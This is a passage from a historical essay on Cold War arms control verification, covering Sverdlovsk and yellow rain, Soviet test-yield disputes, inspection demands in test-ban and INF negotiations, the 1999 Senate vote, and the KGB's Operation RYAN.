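But tissue from the autopsies showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. Two Sverdlovsk pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept the tissue, and they published the findings with American colleagues in 1993. In 1994 a team that Meselson had taken to the city reported 66 deaths and mapped where the victims had been in the daytime. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from the military compound, and animals had died farther out along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April 1979, and the team concluded that the compound had released an aerosol of anthrax that day. Boris Yeltsin had already said in 1992 that the military was responsible.

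The accident exposed one site in a much larger system. Soon after signing the convention, Soviet leaders had created a nominally civilian organization, Biopreparat, and used it to hide research and production. The whole program eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Western governments learned its extent only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Biopreparat's former deputy chief, Ken Alibek, followed him to the West in 1992 and gave a fuller account.

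The Reagan administration was right to say in 1984 that Moscow had an offensive biological weapons program. But it could not determine the program's size from an outbreak near a military site and scattered intelligence. Those who feared Soviet cheating had underestimated it in this case, and those who waited for proof had trusted Moscow too much.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig said that the Soviet Union and its allies were using toxins against people in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft spraying a yellow substance, after which villagers fell ill and some died. The United States collected leaves and pebbles with yellow spots, and one American laboratory found trichothecenes, poisons made by fungi, in a few samples. If the charge was true, Moscow had broken both the 1972 convention and the Geneva Protocol of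 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The Soviet Union denied the charge, and Soviet scientists proposed that American defoliants used in the Vietnam War had encouraged toxic fungi to grow.

Other laboratories, including Britain's chemical defense establishment at Porton Down, failed to find the toxins in the samples they tested, but they did find pollen. Meselson and his colleagues, including the bee specialist Thomas Seeley, showed that the spots matched the droppings of wild Asian honeybees. The pollen grains had lost their protein, as they do when bees digest them. Whole colonies of these bees sometimes defecate in flight, which produces a shower of yellow drops. An American government team that worked in Thailand from 1983 to 1985 could not confirm the refugees' reports of attacks.

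The US government never withdrew the accusation, and some former officials still defend it. They argue that bee droppings do not explain the illnesses or the accounts of aircraft. Someone may have attacked Hmong villages with another chemical, but their argument does not support the specific charge, which depended on toxin measurements that other laboratories could not reproduce.

Meselson was right about yellow rain but, for several years, too ready to believe the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk. Many American officials were right to doubt that account but wrong about yellow rain. Moscow's illegal biological weapons program made the yellow rain allegation more likely to be true, but proving it still required finding Soviet toxins in the samples.

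### Nuclear tests and the 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty barred underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. Because designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the parties agreed that slightly exceeding the limit by accident once or twice a year would not count as a violation.

American seismologists estimated Soviet yields from the size of the waves that reached distant instruments. For explosions at a given site, the seismic magnitude m rises with the yield Y, in kilotons, roughly as

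m = a + b log₁₀ Y.

The slope b is about 0.8. The constant a depends on the rock around the explosion and the layers of the Earth beneath it. The United States knew the yields of its own tests in Nevada, so it could calculate the value of a for that site. It did not have yields for tests at the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the waves' energy, while the older, colder rock under Semipalatinsk lets more of it through, so the same bomb produces a larger signal from Semipalatinsk. If the difference is δ units of magnitude and an analyst ignores it, the estimated yield is too high by a factor of 10^(δ/b). Seismologists eventually put δ at about 0.4. With b = 0.8, the factor is 10^0.5, or 3.2, and a legal test of 150 kilotons looks like one of about 470. An analyst who corrects for only half the difference still gets about 270.

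In 1986 the CIA changed its method, which lowered its estimates by about 20 percent, but this correction was too small.

Random error also made some legal tests look like violations. In the 1980s officials described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two. Suppose this range covers 95 percent of the errors, errors are as likely to be high as low, and a country explodes ten bombs of exactly 150 kilotons, the limit. On average, five will appear to exceed the limit and two of those will appear to exceed 200 kilotons. The chance that none looks too large is (1/2)^10, about one in a thousand. A single high reading was therefore weak evidence of a violation, and analysts had to look at the whole series of tests.

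Moscow denied the charge and said the United States had itself exceeded the limit. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the evidence in 1988 and found the pattern of Soviet tests consistent with a country observing the 150-kiloton limit. An American measurement at Semipalatinsk that September, and yields of older tests that Soviet scientists published in 1989, supported the larger correction for the site's geology. The administration's case for a "likely" violation had depended heavily on a calibration error, although this evidence does not prove that every Soviet test stayed under the limit.

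In July 1986, a team of private scientists led by Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, began setting up seismic stations around the Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk. Hoffman found that the Soviet military had opposed the visit and agreed only on condition that the instruments be turned off if testing resumed. The project showed that Moscow could accept foreign monitors, but it could not settle the argument about yields because its instruments never recorded a Soviet nuclear test there.

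### The SS-25 and the SS-16

The Soviet Union named the SS-24 as the one new type of ICBM that SALT II allowed it, then tested the SS-25, a mobile missile with one warhead. Moscow said the SS-25 was a modernized version of the SS-13, a 1960s missile, and that the changes were within the treaty's 5 percent limit.

In January 1984 American analysts had data from only one suitable test. They argued that the SS-25 was probably too different from the SS-13 to be the same type. If it was the same type, they said, it broke another rule, which required the warhead of such a missile to make up at least half of the throw-weight. That rule existed because a missile with a lot of unused payload could quickly be given extra warheads. In December 1985 the administration dropped the word "probable" and said the SS-25's throw-weight exceeded the SS-13's by more than 5 percent. Moscow answered that the Americans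 had miscalculated the SS-13's throw-weight.

Soviet figures declared for the 1991 START treaty support the American side. They give the SS-13 a throw-weight of about 600 kilograms and the SS-25 about 1,000, an increase of two-thirds. START's rules were not exactly the same as SALT II's, so the comparison doesn't settle the legal question, but the difference in rules would have to be very large to bring the increase under 5 percent. The military harm was modest, because a mobile missile with a single warhead is hard to destroy and inefficient for a first strike. American strategists were then recommending a similar missile for the United States.

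The administration suspected that Moscow was keeping some SS-16s, a banned mobile missile, at Plesetsk in northern Russia. Garthoff says the Soviet Union deployed none, but some Russian histories of the missile forces describe a few dozen at Plesetsk until the mid-1980s. If those histories are correct, the administration was right, although a few dozen missiles would have added little to a force of well over a thousand.

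Moscow took more care over the main numerical limits. A British minister told Parliament in July 1986 that the Soviet Union had been withdrawing older missiles and submarines as it deployed new ones, to stay within the SALT ceilings (Hansard, 1986).

### Which violations mattered, and which were found

The biological program was the most dangerous violation and the one the West understood least. Harold Brown had argued that cheating large enough to matter would come to light in time, but this program did not. His argument was about missiles, which need silos and test flights that satellites and radars can observe. A fermenter for growing anthrax fits in an ordinary building and can look like equipment for making vaccines, and the convention gave nobody the right to go in. It is hard to say how much the weapons would have added to the Soviet nuclear arsenal in a war, but the United States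 had closed its own offensive program and could not prepare well against weapons it knew so little about.

American sensors found the violations involving large structures and missiles, although they were slow to find the Krasnoyarsk radar. Years passed between the Soviet decision to build it and the first American complaint. The United States still had time to respond, because the radar was unfinished and a nationwide missile defense would have needed many other parts that satellites could see.

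This record gives some support to the view that Moscow cheated most where it was least likely to be caught, and therefore to demands for inspection. Krasnoyarsk does not fit that view well, because Soviet leaders put an enormous building where American satellites could easily see it in order to save money. The record also weakens the case for optimism about Soviet compliance. Graybeal told senators in 1979 that he did not believe Moscow would sign an agreement it planned to cheat on, but by then it had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention for years.

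Soviet secrecy made both kinds of mistake easier, because it hid weakness as well as cheating. In 1985 the Pentagon claimed that the Soviet Union had two ground-based lasers able to attack satellites, and published a drawing of one at the Sary Shagan test range. Hoffman writes that the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov proposed in February 1987 to let Americans see the site, but the Central Committee refused after its staff warned that visitors would quickly notice how old the equipment was. When Velikhov brought a group there in July 1989, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel found lasers comparable to industrial models on sale in the West.

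## How can a verification demand be used to defeat a treaty?

A government that demands more inspection than its rival will accept may sincerely fear cheating. As the model of required detection showed, an official with a dark enough view of the rival will want near-certain detection, which perhaps no rival would grant. The government may also be bargaining and expect to settle for less. Or it may want no treaty and prefer that the rival be the one to refuse.

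All three motives can produce the same demand, so outsiders have to judge the motive from how the government behaves. One test is whether it said in advance what would satisfy it. Another is what it does when the other side agrees, since a bargainer usually settles, while an opponent of the treaty finds something else to ask for. It also matters whether the government would admit the same inspectors to its own territory, and whether the people pressing the demand dislike the treaty for other reasons.

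None of these tests is conclusive. New evidence can justify a new demand, and a person can sincerely hold two objections at once. Officials in one government can also support the same demand for different reasons.

### Seven inspections or three

In the early 1960s scientists could detect many underground nuclear explosions with seismographs but could not always tell them from earthquakes. The United States and Britain therefore wanted a test ban to include a yearly quota of visits to the sites of unexplained tremors. In 1960 the Soviet Union offered three a year, and the United States was soon asking for twenty. Late in 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer and said each country's own instruments were enough.

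Khrushchev again offered two or three visits in December 1962. He believed that Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, had told a Soviet colleague that this number would be enough. Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. The two sides discussed the matter at ten meetings in January 1963, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The United States lowered its demand to seven, but Khrushchev stayed at three.

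Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who visited Khrushchev that April, later published the Soviet leader's account. Khrushchev told him that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three inspections because he thought this would secure a treaty, and that the American reply had made him look foolish. He believed Washington had raised its demand after he met it. But the number of inspections the United States formally demanded had only fallen, so a misunderstanding explains the episode better than bad faith does.

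An invented example shows what the numbers meant. Suppose seismographs record 40 unexplained events in a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors choose which events to visit at random. With k visits, the chance that they miss all five tests is

C(35, k) / C(40, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Three visits give a 34% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven give 64%. If only one event is a test, the chances are 7.5% and 17.5%. Real inspectors would have picked the most suspicious events, which would have improved the odds, but they might also have reached the right place and found nothing. Four more visits would have made a series of secret tests much riskier, though neither quota came close to certainty.

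In a March 1963 commentary, The Harvard Crimson argued that by asking for only seven inspections the United States had "tacitly admitted" that it needed very few. The argument is partly fair, since no calculation pointed to exactly seven. But American research had recently found that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes of the relevant size than scientists had thought. With fewer false alarms to check, the United States could safely ask for fewer inspections.

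The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed. Some American military leaders opposed a full test ban because they wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons, and Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. A demand for seven inspections could therefore reflect fear of cheating, bargaining with Moscow and an effort to win over senators all at once.

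There is little evidence that Kennedy wanted the talks to fail. He reduced the number of inspections he demanded, and the quota would have applied to American territory too. In August 1963 his Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground and needed no inspections. The Arms Control Association's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* says that Kennedy settled for this because Khrushchev resisted on-site inspection. Nobody knows whether the two men would have agreed on five inspections. They had also not agreed how large an area inspectors could search or how they would choose it, and disagreement on either question could have prevented a deal.

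### Measuring test yields on site

By 1974 Moscow was pressing for a full test ban and Washington was resisting, citing verification and the need to keep its weapons reliable. They agreed instead on the 150-kiloton limit of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which relied on seismographs for verification. The Senate had not approved it when Reagan took office.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the agreement as a warning against signing treaties before securing "ironclad verification requirements". On 14 March 1986, Reagan proposed to meet that objection by having Moscow accept CORRTEX, an American method of measuring yield at the test site (Reagan Library, 1986). Technicians lower a cable into the ground near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments record how fast it shortens, which shows how powerful the explosion was.

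A direct measurement at the Soviet test site could help correct the American overestimates of Soviet yields. *Science* magazine's *Test ban compliance* described seismic estimates as too inaccurate for effective verification, although other experts thought better calibration would fix most of the problem.

But CORRTEX could not help verify a full ban. Its sensor has to be very close to the bomb, as a British defense minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1986), and a government testing in secret will not let anyone install one. Reagan made his offer while the Soviet Union was observing a moratorium on tests and urging the United States to join. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Offers New Plan on A-Tests* quotes Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger saying that the United States had to make sure its weapons worked, "and you have to do that by having tests."

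Reagan had also declined to resume talks on a full test ban, citing verification problems. In 1984, the Canadian group Science for Peace reported that two geophysicists, Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden, disagreed, arguing that advances in seismology had made it possible to verify a full ban without on-site inspections. Even if they were right, Weinberger's reason for testing would have remained.

The Soviets at first objected that CORRTEX would let Americans spy on their test site. They dropped that objection and agreed to joint experiments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. In March 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Seem Near Accord on Verifying Limited A-Tests* reported that the two sides still had to settle whether and how often each could install instruments at the other's site. Soviet scientists measured an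 explosion in Nevada that August, and Americans measured one near Semipalatinsk in September.

In 1990 the two governments signed a new verification protocol that allowed on-site yield measurement for tests planned above 50 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0, and it entered into force that December, two months after the last Soviet test.

The United States asked for on-site measurement twelve years after signing the threshold treaty, so it had not fixed its standard in advance. But it accepted the same measurements in Nevada and ratified the treaty once Moscow agreed, so the demand delayed the treaty without defeating it. The work on yields also gave the administration an arms control program that did not require it to stop testing, a motive that Weinberger's statement makes unusually easy to document.

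### "Anywhere, anytime"

During the 1987 negotiations on the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union began to accept a verification demand that many people had thought it would refuse. At the start of that year, the American and Soviet governments planned to remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe and let each side keep 100 warheads elsewhere.

On 12 March the United States presented its inspection plan. Each side would station about 200 inspectors at six to 14 of the other's missile facilities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*. Inspectors could also visit any suspect site at short notice, and the host could not refuse. An official conceded that the Soviets could ask to see CIA headquarters, but said Washington would then ask to see the KGB's. Few American officials expected Moscow to accept the whole package.

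Some US officials were already uneasy about applying verification at home. Secretary of State George Shultz said that month that it was easy to talk about verification, "but when it comes home to roost, it is a different matter" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, 1987). Frank Carlucci, the national security adviser, described American intelligence agencies as divided over letting Soviet inspectors into US plants (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *In Focus*).

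Gorbachev told Shultz on 14 April that he would go further than the Americans on verification. The National Security Archive (2019), which has published records from both sides, says that the Soviets surprised US officials by accepting the American approach to inspection. But the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency history that Staples (1988) sent to other government departments in *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* makes the acceptance look less complete. In their draft treaty of 27 April, the Soviets left out inspections of suspect sites but elsewhere asked for more than the Americans had, including access to US bases in third countries and to private factories. The agency's staff complained that Soviet negotiators could not explain important parts of their own proposal.

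Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator at the INF talks, also doubted that Moscow would have carried out everything it offered. In an oral history published by ADST (2016), which collects diplomats' recollections, he said the Soviets were partly trying to score propaganda points and had noticed that American officials were struggling with their own plan.

Glitman called the struggle the "nightmare, dream" syndrome. Officials would imagine a way to cheat, design an inspection to stop it, and then wake up to another. Robert Linhard of the National Security Council staff called the result the "Fruit Loops problem", because the Soviets could have demanded to search a breakfast cereal factory and the United States would have had to let them in. Glitman's account weakens one of the tests of motive, because these officials kept raising their demands even though they were trying to finish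 a treaty.

On 22 July Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all the missiles, including those carrying the 100 warheads that the earlier plan would have allowed each side. Soon afterward Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze proposed very strict inspections of chemical weapons sites, missile sites and factories. Time reported that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies were resisting the American plan because they now feared that Moscow might agree to it. A Pentagon official said that the idea of Soviet inspectors "tramping through" a Martin Marietta missile plant had exasperated his colleagues.

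On 25 August the United States narrowed its proposal, dropping the resident inspectors at missile plants and asking for far fewer surprise inspections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*. Officials explained that a complete ban was easier to verify. If each side could keep some missiles, its legal factories and test flights could help hide illegal ones, but under a complete ban a single sighting would prove a violation.

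That argument was sound, but it does not fully explain the retreat. Inspections of suspect sites were meant to find missiles hidden in places like a secret warehouse, and a complete ban would not help with that. James Hackett of the Heritage Foundation complained that the new plan could not guarantee Soviet compliance. Weinberger gave another reason for the change: Moscow must not use inspections to acquire American technology. According to the agency's history, officials did weigh the benefits of searching suspect sites against the drawbacks of admitting Soviet inspectors to sensitive or private property. They decided to stop short of "anywhere, anytime" inspections.

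In October the Soviets disclosed that the first stage of the banned SS-20 closely resembled that of the SS-25, which they were allowed to keep. To show that they were not building SS-20s, they proposed that American inspectors continuously monitor the factory at Votkinsk, reviving an idea that Washington had dropped in August. In return the United States let Soviet inspectors monitor a plant at Magna, Utah, where a contractor had made stages for the American Pershing II missile.

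### What the INF Treaty contained

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. The treaty required each side to declare its missiles, launchers and bases, and to supply photographs and site diagrams. Inspectors checked these declarations at the start and watched the missiles being destroyed.

For 13 years, each side could also inspect the other's declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and 10 times a year by the end. Inspectors named the site only after they had entered the country. Their hosts then had nine hours to take them there, according to a Soviet description reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Neither side could demand to see a site the other had not declared.

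At Votkinsk, up to 30 resident Americans could scan every missile canister that left the factory and open eight a year. If one canister in ten had held a banned missile, eight random openings would have had about a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of finding at least one. Over three years, the chance would have been 92%, and the scanner made cheating riskier still. The Soviets also had to open the roofs of SS-25 garages for American satellites on request, up to six times a year.

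Brookings (2016) puts the total number of missiles destroyed at 2,692. Glitman called the inspection system "the most stringent verification program ever", though not a perfect one. No earlier US treaty had provided for American inspectors on Soviet soil (Carnegie Endowment, 2007).

Supporters of Reagan's approach argue that tough demands produced this result, and they have good evidence from the negotiating history. The Soviet draft followed the structure of the American one. Soviet negotiators at first wanted inspectors only to count the missiles their hosts showed them, and they resisted short-notice visits. They gave way on both points after the Americans insisted.

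But the Americans could insist on those measures because they were willing to accept them too. The final treaty did not include their most extreme demand, access to any suspect site. Gorbachev's need for an agreement also mattered, as earlier Soviet leaders had consistently refused strict inspection. In a February 1987 memorandum in the National Security Archive's collection, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued that because the right wing dominated Reagan's government, only major new initiatives could get it to negotiate seriously.

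Some American officials probably did want the talks to fail. In 2012 the *Foreign Service Journal* published a recollection that "substantial elements" of the administration opposed any agreement that could be reached, and backed "anywhere, anytime" inspections because they were unrealistic. *Time* had reported something similar in 1987. Neither account names these officials or quotes them admitting it.

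Others had honest doubts. In an internal CIA note to the agency's two top officials in August 1985, the writer asked why the United States would want an agreement so detailed that it needed on-site inspection, when the other party was hostile and secretive. The note was not meant for the public or the Soviets, so it is better evidence of what the writer believed than a speech would be.

### The Senate vote of 1999

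The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Its monitoring network was planned to have 321 stations, which would detect tremors in the ground and sound waves in the sea and air, and collect radioactive particles and gases. The Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999. 48 senators voted for it and 51 against, leaving it 19 votes short of the two-thirds it needed.

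Verification was one of the opponents' main arguments. The network's designers expected it to detect explosions of about one kiloton anywhere in the world, if the testing country did not try to hide them. Ten days before the vote, the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to be sure that Moscow was complying. Opponents also pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. They said this could shrink the signal by a factor of 70, making a 70-kiloton test look like a one-kiloton test.

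The factor of 70 came from a real experiment. In 1966 American scientists exploded a 0.38-kiloton device in a cavity that an earlier nuclear test had left in Mississippi salt. But applying it to a much larger bomb produces a worst case. In salt, the radius of the cavity needed for full muffling is roughly

r = 25 × Y^(1/3) meters,

where Y is the yield in kilotons. A one-kiloton bomb needs a cavity 50 meters across. A 70-kiloton bomb needs one more than 200 meters across, with 70 times the volume, deep underground. The country would have to dig it without satellites noticing and then keep the radioactive gas from leaking out. In 2002 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that no country could be confident of hiding a test above one or two kilotons, even with such methods.

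The same panel found that the network could detect ordinary explosions of about 0.1 kilotons in hard rock across Europe, Asia, North America and North Africa, a tenth of the yield its designers had promised it would detect. North Korea's first nuclear explosion, in October 2006, had a yield below one kiloton, and more than 20 seismic stations recorded it even though the network was only partly built. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon that matched a release from the test site. The network also detected all five of North Korea's later announced tests, up to the largest in 2017.

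Opponents can fairly reply that North Korea was not trying to hide. It announced its tests and carried them out at one known site, without any sign of muffling. Its tests show that the network detects ordinary explosions better than it was designed to, but they are little evidence of how well it would detect a tiny or well-muffled one. Distant instruments may all miss a test with a yield of a few tons. In 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably conducting tests that broke the zero-yield standard, though he did not publish evidence.

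Small signals can also cause false alarms. In August 1997 American officials suspected that a tremor came from a Russian weapon test on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists traced it to under the sea, about 130 kilometers from the test site, and concluded that it was probably an earthquake.

The two camps also disagreed about whether tests too small to detect mattered. Supporters said that a new nuclear state would learn little from them and that an experienced one did not need them. Opponents said that Russia could use them to maintain or improve its weapons while the United States obeyed the ban. Because the treaty's limit is zero, some violations will always be too small to detect. A senator who insisted on detecting every explosion was asking for something no monitoring network could provide, and the opponents never agreed on a higher detection threshold that would have satisfied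 them.

Many of them also objected to the treaty for a reason that better monitoring could not address. Senator Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican who helped organize the opposition, argued that the United States might need to test to keep its own weapons safe and reliable. Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, raised the same concern along with doubts about verification and enforcement. He had supported earlier arms control treaties, so it is hard to dismiss his doubts about verification as a pretext.

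### How far the four cases reveal motive

| | Test ban quota, 1962–63 | Yield measurement, 1986–90 | INF inspections, 1987 | Senate vote, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fixed in advance? | no | no | no | no |
| Did it rise when met? | Khrushchev thought so, but the formal demand fell | no | no, it fell | unclear |
| Acceptable at home? | yes, on paper | yes | only in part | not at issue |
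| Did advocates oppose the treaty for other reasons? | some did | a full ban, yes; the threshold treaty, no | some did, according to colleagues | many did, openly |

The standard was not fixed in advance in any of the four cases, including the two that ended in ratified treaties, so the lack of a fixed standard is poor evidence that a demand was meant to defeat a treaty. What happened after the other side accepted the demand is better evidence. Soviet acceptance led to ratification of the threshold treaty, and it showed how little of the INF plan American agencies wanted to apply to themselves. In 1963 Khrushchev never accepted seven inspections, so nobody learned whether Washington would have asked for more.

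The motives of leading opponents are fairly clear only in the 1999 case, because they said openly that the United States might need to test nuclear weapons. The Reagan administration was equally open about not wanting a full test ban, but its demand for on-site measurement applied to a different treaty, which the United States later ratified. The evidence that some officials wanted the INF talks to fail comes from other people, and it cannot show how many officials did. In the 1963 dispute, fear and bargaining are more likely explanations than sabotage, but the evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

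Even if we could prove the motive behind a verification demand, we could not predict its effect from that alone. Officials who backed "anywhere, anytime" inspections to prevent an INF agreement helped start a negotiation that ended with American inspectors living beside a Soviet missile factory. Kennedy seems to have wanted a full test ban, but his request for seven inspections helped prevent one.

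## Did Soviet intelligence make worst-case estimates of the United States?

From 1981 until late 1991, weeks before the Soviet Union collapsed, Soviet intelligence officers looked for signs that the United States was about to start a nuclear war. The search was called Operation RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Soviet intelligence started from a worst case, that Washington might strike without warning, and sent officers to find evidence for it. It is less certain whether Soviet leaders actually expected such an attack.

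### Who ordered the search

Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, announced the operation to a closed meeting of KGB officers in May 1981. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer 1997), a study for the CIA's history center, describes how Leonid Brezhnev spoke first about his worries over the new Reagan administration. Andropov then said flatly that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, and that the KGB would work with the GRU, the military intelligence service, to detect it. The National Security Archive (2018) has published texts of the speeches he gave to KGB officers that year.

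Nobody has established what prompted the order. Fischer suspects a secret American program of air and naval probes, which began in February 1981. American bombers flew straight toward Soviet airspace and turned back at the last moment. That August and September, 83 allied ships kept radio silence and jammed radar to pass between Greenland and Scotland undetected by Soviet forces. The United States meant the probes to deter Moscow, but they also showed that a large force could get past Soviet warning systems.

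The probes cannot explain all of Andropov's fear. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, recalled a gloomy conversation with him in February 1980, when Jimmy Carter was still president. Andropov already thought nuclear war might be a real threat. Many senior Soviet officials also remembered June 1941, when Germany's invasion caught the Soviet Union unprepared.

Even so, Andropov may not have believed everything he told the KGB. In July 1981, two months after the meeting, he told Erich Mielke, East Germany's minister of state security, that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He thought it wanted enough superiority to checkmate Moscow without fighting. Miles found this conversation in the East German files for *The War Scare That Wasn't*, a 2020 article in the *Journal of Cold War Studies*. Andropov's remarks to Mielke sound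 like a best estimate, while in his May speech he treated the worst case as a fact. An intelligence chief can reasonably order a search for something he considers unlikely, but Andropov did not describe the search to his officers that way.

### What officers abroad had to count

KGB stations in the United States, Western Europe, Japan and some other countries received their first RYAN instructions in November 1981. The best-known instructions went to the London station on 17 February 1983. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for Britain, copied them and later published them with the historian Christopher Andrew.

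According to the instructions, the Soviet Union would have about 20 minutes to react after it detected missiles from American territory and worked out where they were heading. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and the KGB calculated that these could reach their targets in four to six minutes. Moscow therefore wanted to learn of an attack before the launch. The KGB assumed that even a secret decision to attack would require consultations and preparations that an outsider might notice. It told officers to watch government, military and civil defense buildings, meetings between NATO governments, and communications networks, and to recruit service staff and technicians at important sites.

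The KGB listed many more signs in a catalogue dated 26 November 1984, which the University of Maryland Digital Archive holds in translation. Miles writes that officers were to note when secretaries arrived at the White House and other offices, and whether the parking lots were unusually full. They were also to report if officials abruptly left receptions at the same time, or if several former presidents arrived in Washington. Miles also lists blood drives, museums closing to move their collections, large transfers of money to Swiss banks, and the mass slaughter of livestock.

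Most of these things also happen in peacetime. The final list, which the KGB and its allies did not finish until 1986, had 292 items. If each had a 5 percent chance of turning up in an ordinary month, officers would see about 15 of them every month with no attack in preparation. (The 5 percent is invented.)

The 1983 instructions referred to gaining time for "retaliatory measures", but Fischer argues that warning at such an early stage would make more sense if Moscow planned to destroy the American missiles before they took off. This is possible, but early warning would also have helped a government that meant only to retaliate, by giving it time to move leaders into shelters and submarines out to sea.

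### Alarming reports from officers who doubted them

Gordievsky said that Moscow required its stations to send alarming information even when the officers did not believe it. He recalled that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the RYAN warning system seriously. Wolf considered RYAN a "burdensome waste of time" but could not question the order, so he built a situation center with a direct link to Moscow and assigned his West German agents to the search. Mielke, his minister, complained in 1983 that the list of signs was too narrow.

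Yuri Shvets, a KGB officer in Washington, wrote that Moscow used information from RYAN in the Politburo's daily briefing books. So a Soviet leader could read a warning that someone had sent only because Moscow had asked for it.

An example with invented numbers shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose a reader in Moscow thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that an attack is coming. He believes a station would send a certain kind of alarming report 90 percent of the time before an attack and 10 percent of the time otherwise. Each report multiplies his odds of an attack by nine. Five independent reports multiply them by 9⁵, or about 59,000, which raises his estimate of the chance of an attack from 0.1 percent to 98 percent.

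Now suppose officers send whatever they hear, so a station would send such a report 60 percent of the time even in peacetime. Each report should then multiply the odds of an attack by only 1.5, and five should leave the chance below 1 percent. Reports that repeat the same rumor should raise the odds even less.

It is uncertain how seriously anyone in Moscow took the reports in 1983. The KGB's system for evaluating them was unfinished. In July 1984 KGB chairman Viktor Chebrikov created a new division for the work, with 300 new posts according to East German files cited by Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog. Miles concludes that RYAN was still a research project in 1983. That describes its computer system well but understates the work of officers abroad, who had been under orders to collect RYAN information since late 1981.

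### The computer model

The KGB wanted a computer model that could combine more information than its analysts could handle. The fullest description of the model comes from a secret report that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board completed in February 1990. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) published the report with a summary in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, after the National Security Archive had spent 12 years seeking its release. According to the board, Soviet military and economic specialists built a database of 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, including indicators reported by agents abroad. By 1984, the model put Soviet power at 45 percent of American power.

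Jones and colleagues think this information probably came from Gordievsky. Fischer gives a partly similar account, in which the KGB used a computer program in early 1981 to prepare an estimate that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. The East German files confirm that the KGB was developing a computer system for RYAN, but Miles cites nothing in them about 40,000 factors or a score of 45 percent, so those figures are not well established. The accounts may describe two different programs, one that scored the balance of power and another, still unfinished in 1983, that was supposed to recognize an attack.

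Even if the score is authentic, it depended heavily on the weights. Suppose a model has only two factors, tanks and computers. The United States is rated 100 on both, and the Soviet Union is rated 120 for tanks and 20 for computers. With equal weights, the Soviet Union scores 70 percent. If computers count three times as much as tanks, it scores 45 percent on the same evidence.

The score also did not measure whether Washington intended to attack. Team B had inferred Soviet aims from the size and variety of Soviet forces, and a Soviet official who read 45 percent as a warning of war would have made a similar inference. Team B and the KGB also disagreed about who was winning. In 1976 Team B expected Moscow to gain enough superiority within ten years to challenge the West directly. According to Fischer, the KGB reported about halfway through that period that the balance was turning against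 Moscow.

Wolf, the East German, was skeptical of the computer project because earlier Soviet plans to use computers had failed. In Moscow, Vadim Zagladin of the Central Committee staff pointed out that American warning computers had mistaken flocks of geese and forest fires for Soviet attacks, and he thought Soviet systems deserved the same distrust.

### How RYAN differed from Team B

The organizers of Team B had asked whether a good case could be made for a darker view of Soviet aims. The KGB was similarly one-sided, since it asked its officers for signs of an attack but not for evidence against one. Unlike Team B's members, who believed the case they made, many of the officers who reported for RYAN did not believe what they reported.

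Team B was a temporary panel of outsiders who had to argue with the government's own analysts, and leaks soon exposed its conclusions to public criticism. RYAN belonged to the permanent intelligence services and stayed secret for years. Its sponsor became the Soviet leader in November 1982, which gave officers another reason not to question it. Some shared their doubts with each other, but no rival panel was assigned to argue that the United States would not attack.

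Team B and RYAN also had different purposes. Team B wanted to change American estimates of what Moscow might do over the next decade. If it was wrong, the United States might spend too much on weapons or reject a useful treaty. RYAN was supposed to warn of an attack that might be days away, and a false alarm could have contributed to a war.

### The exercise of November 1983

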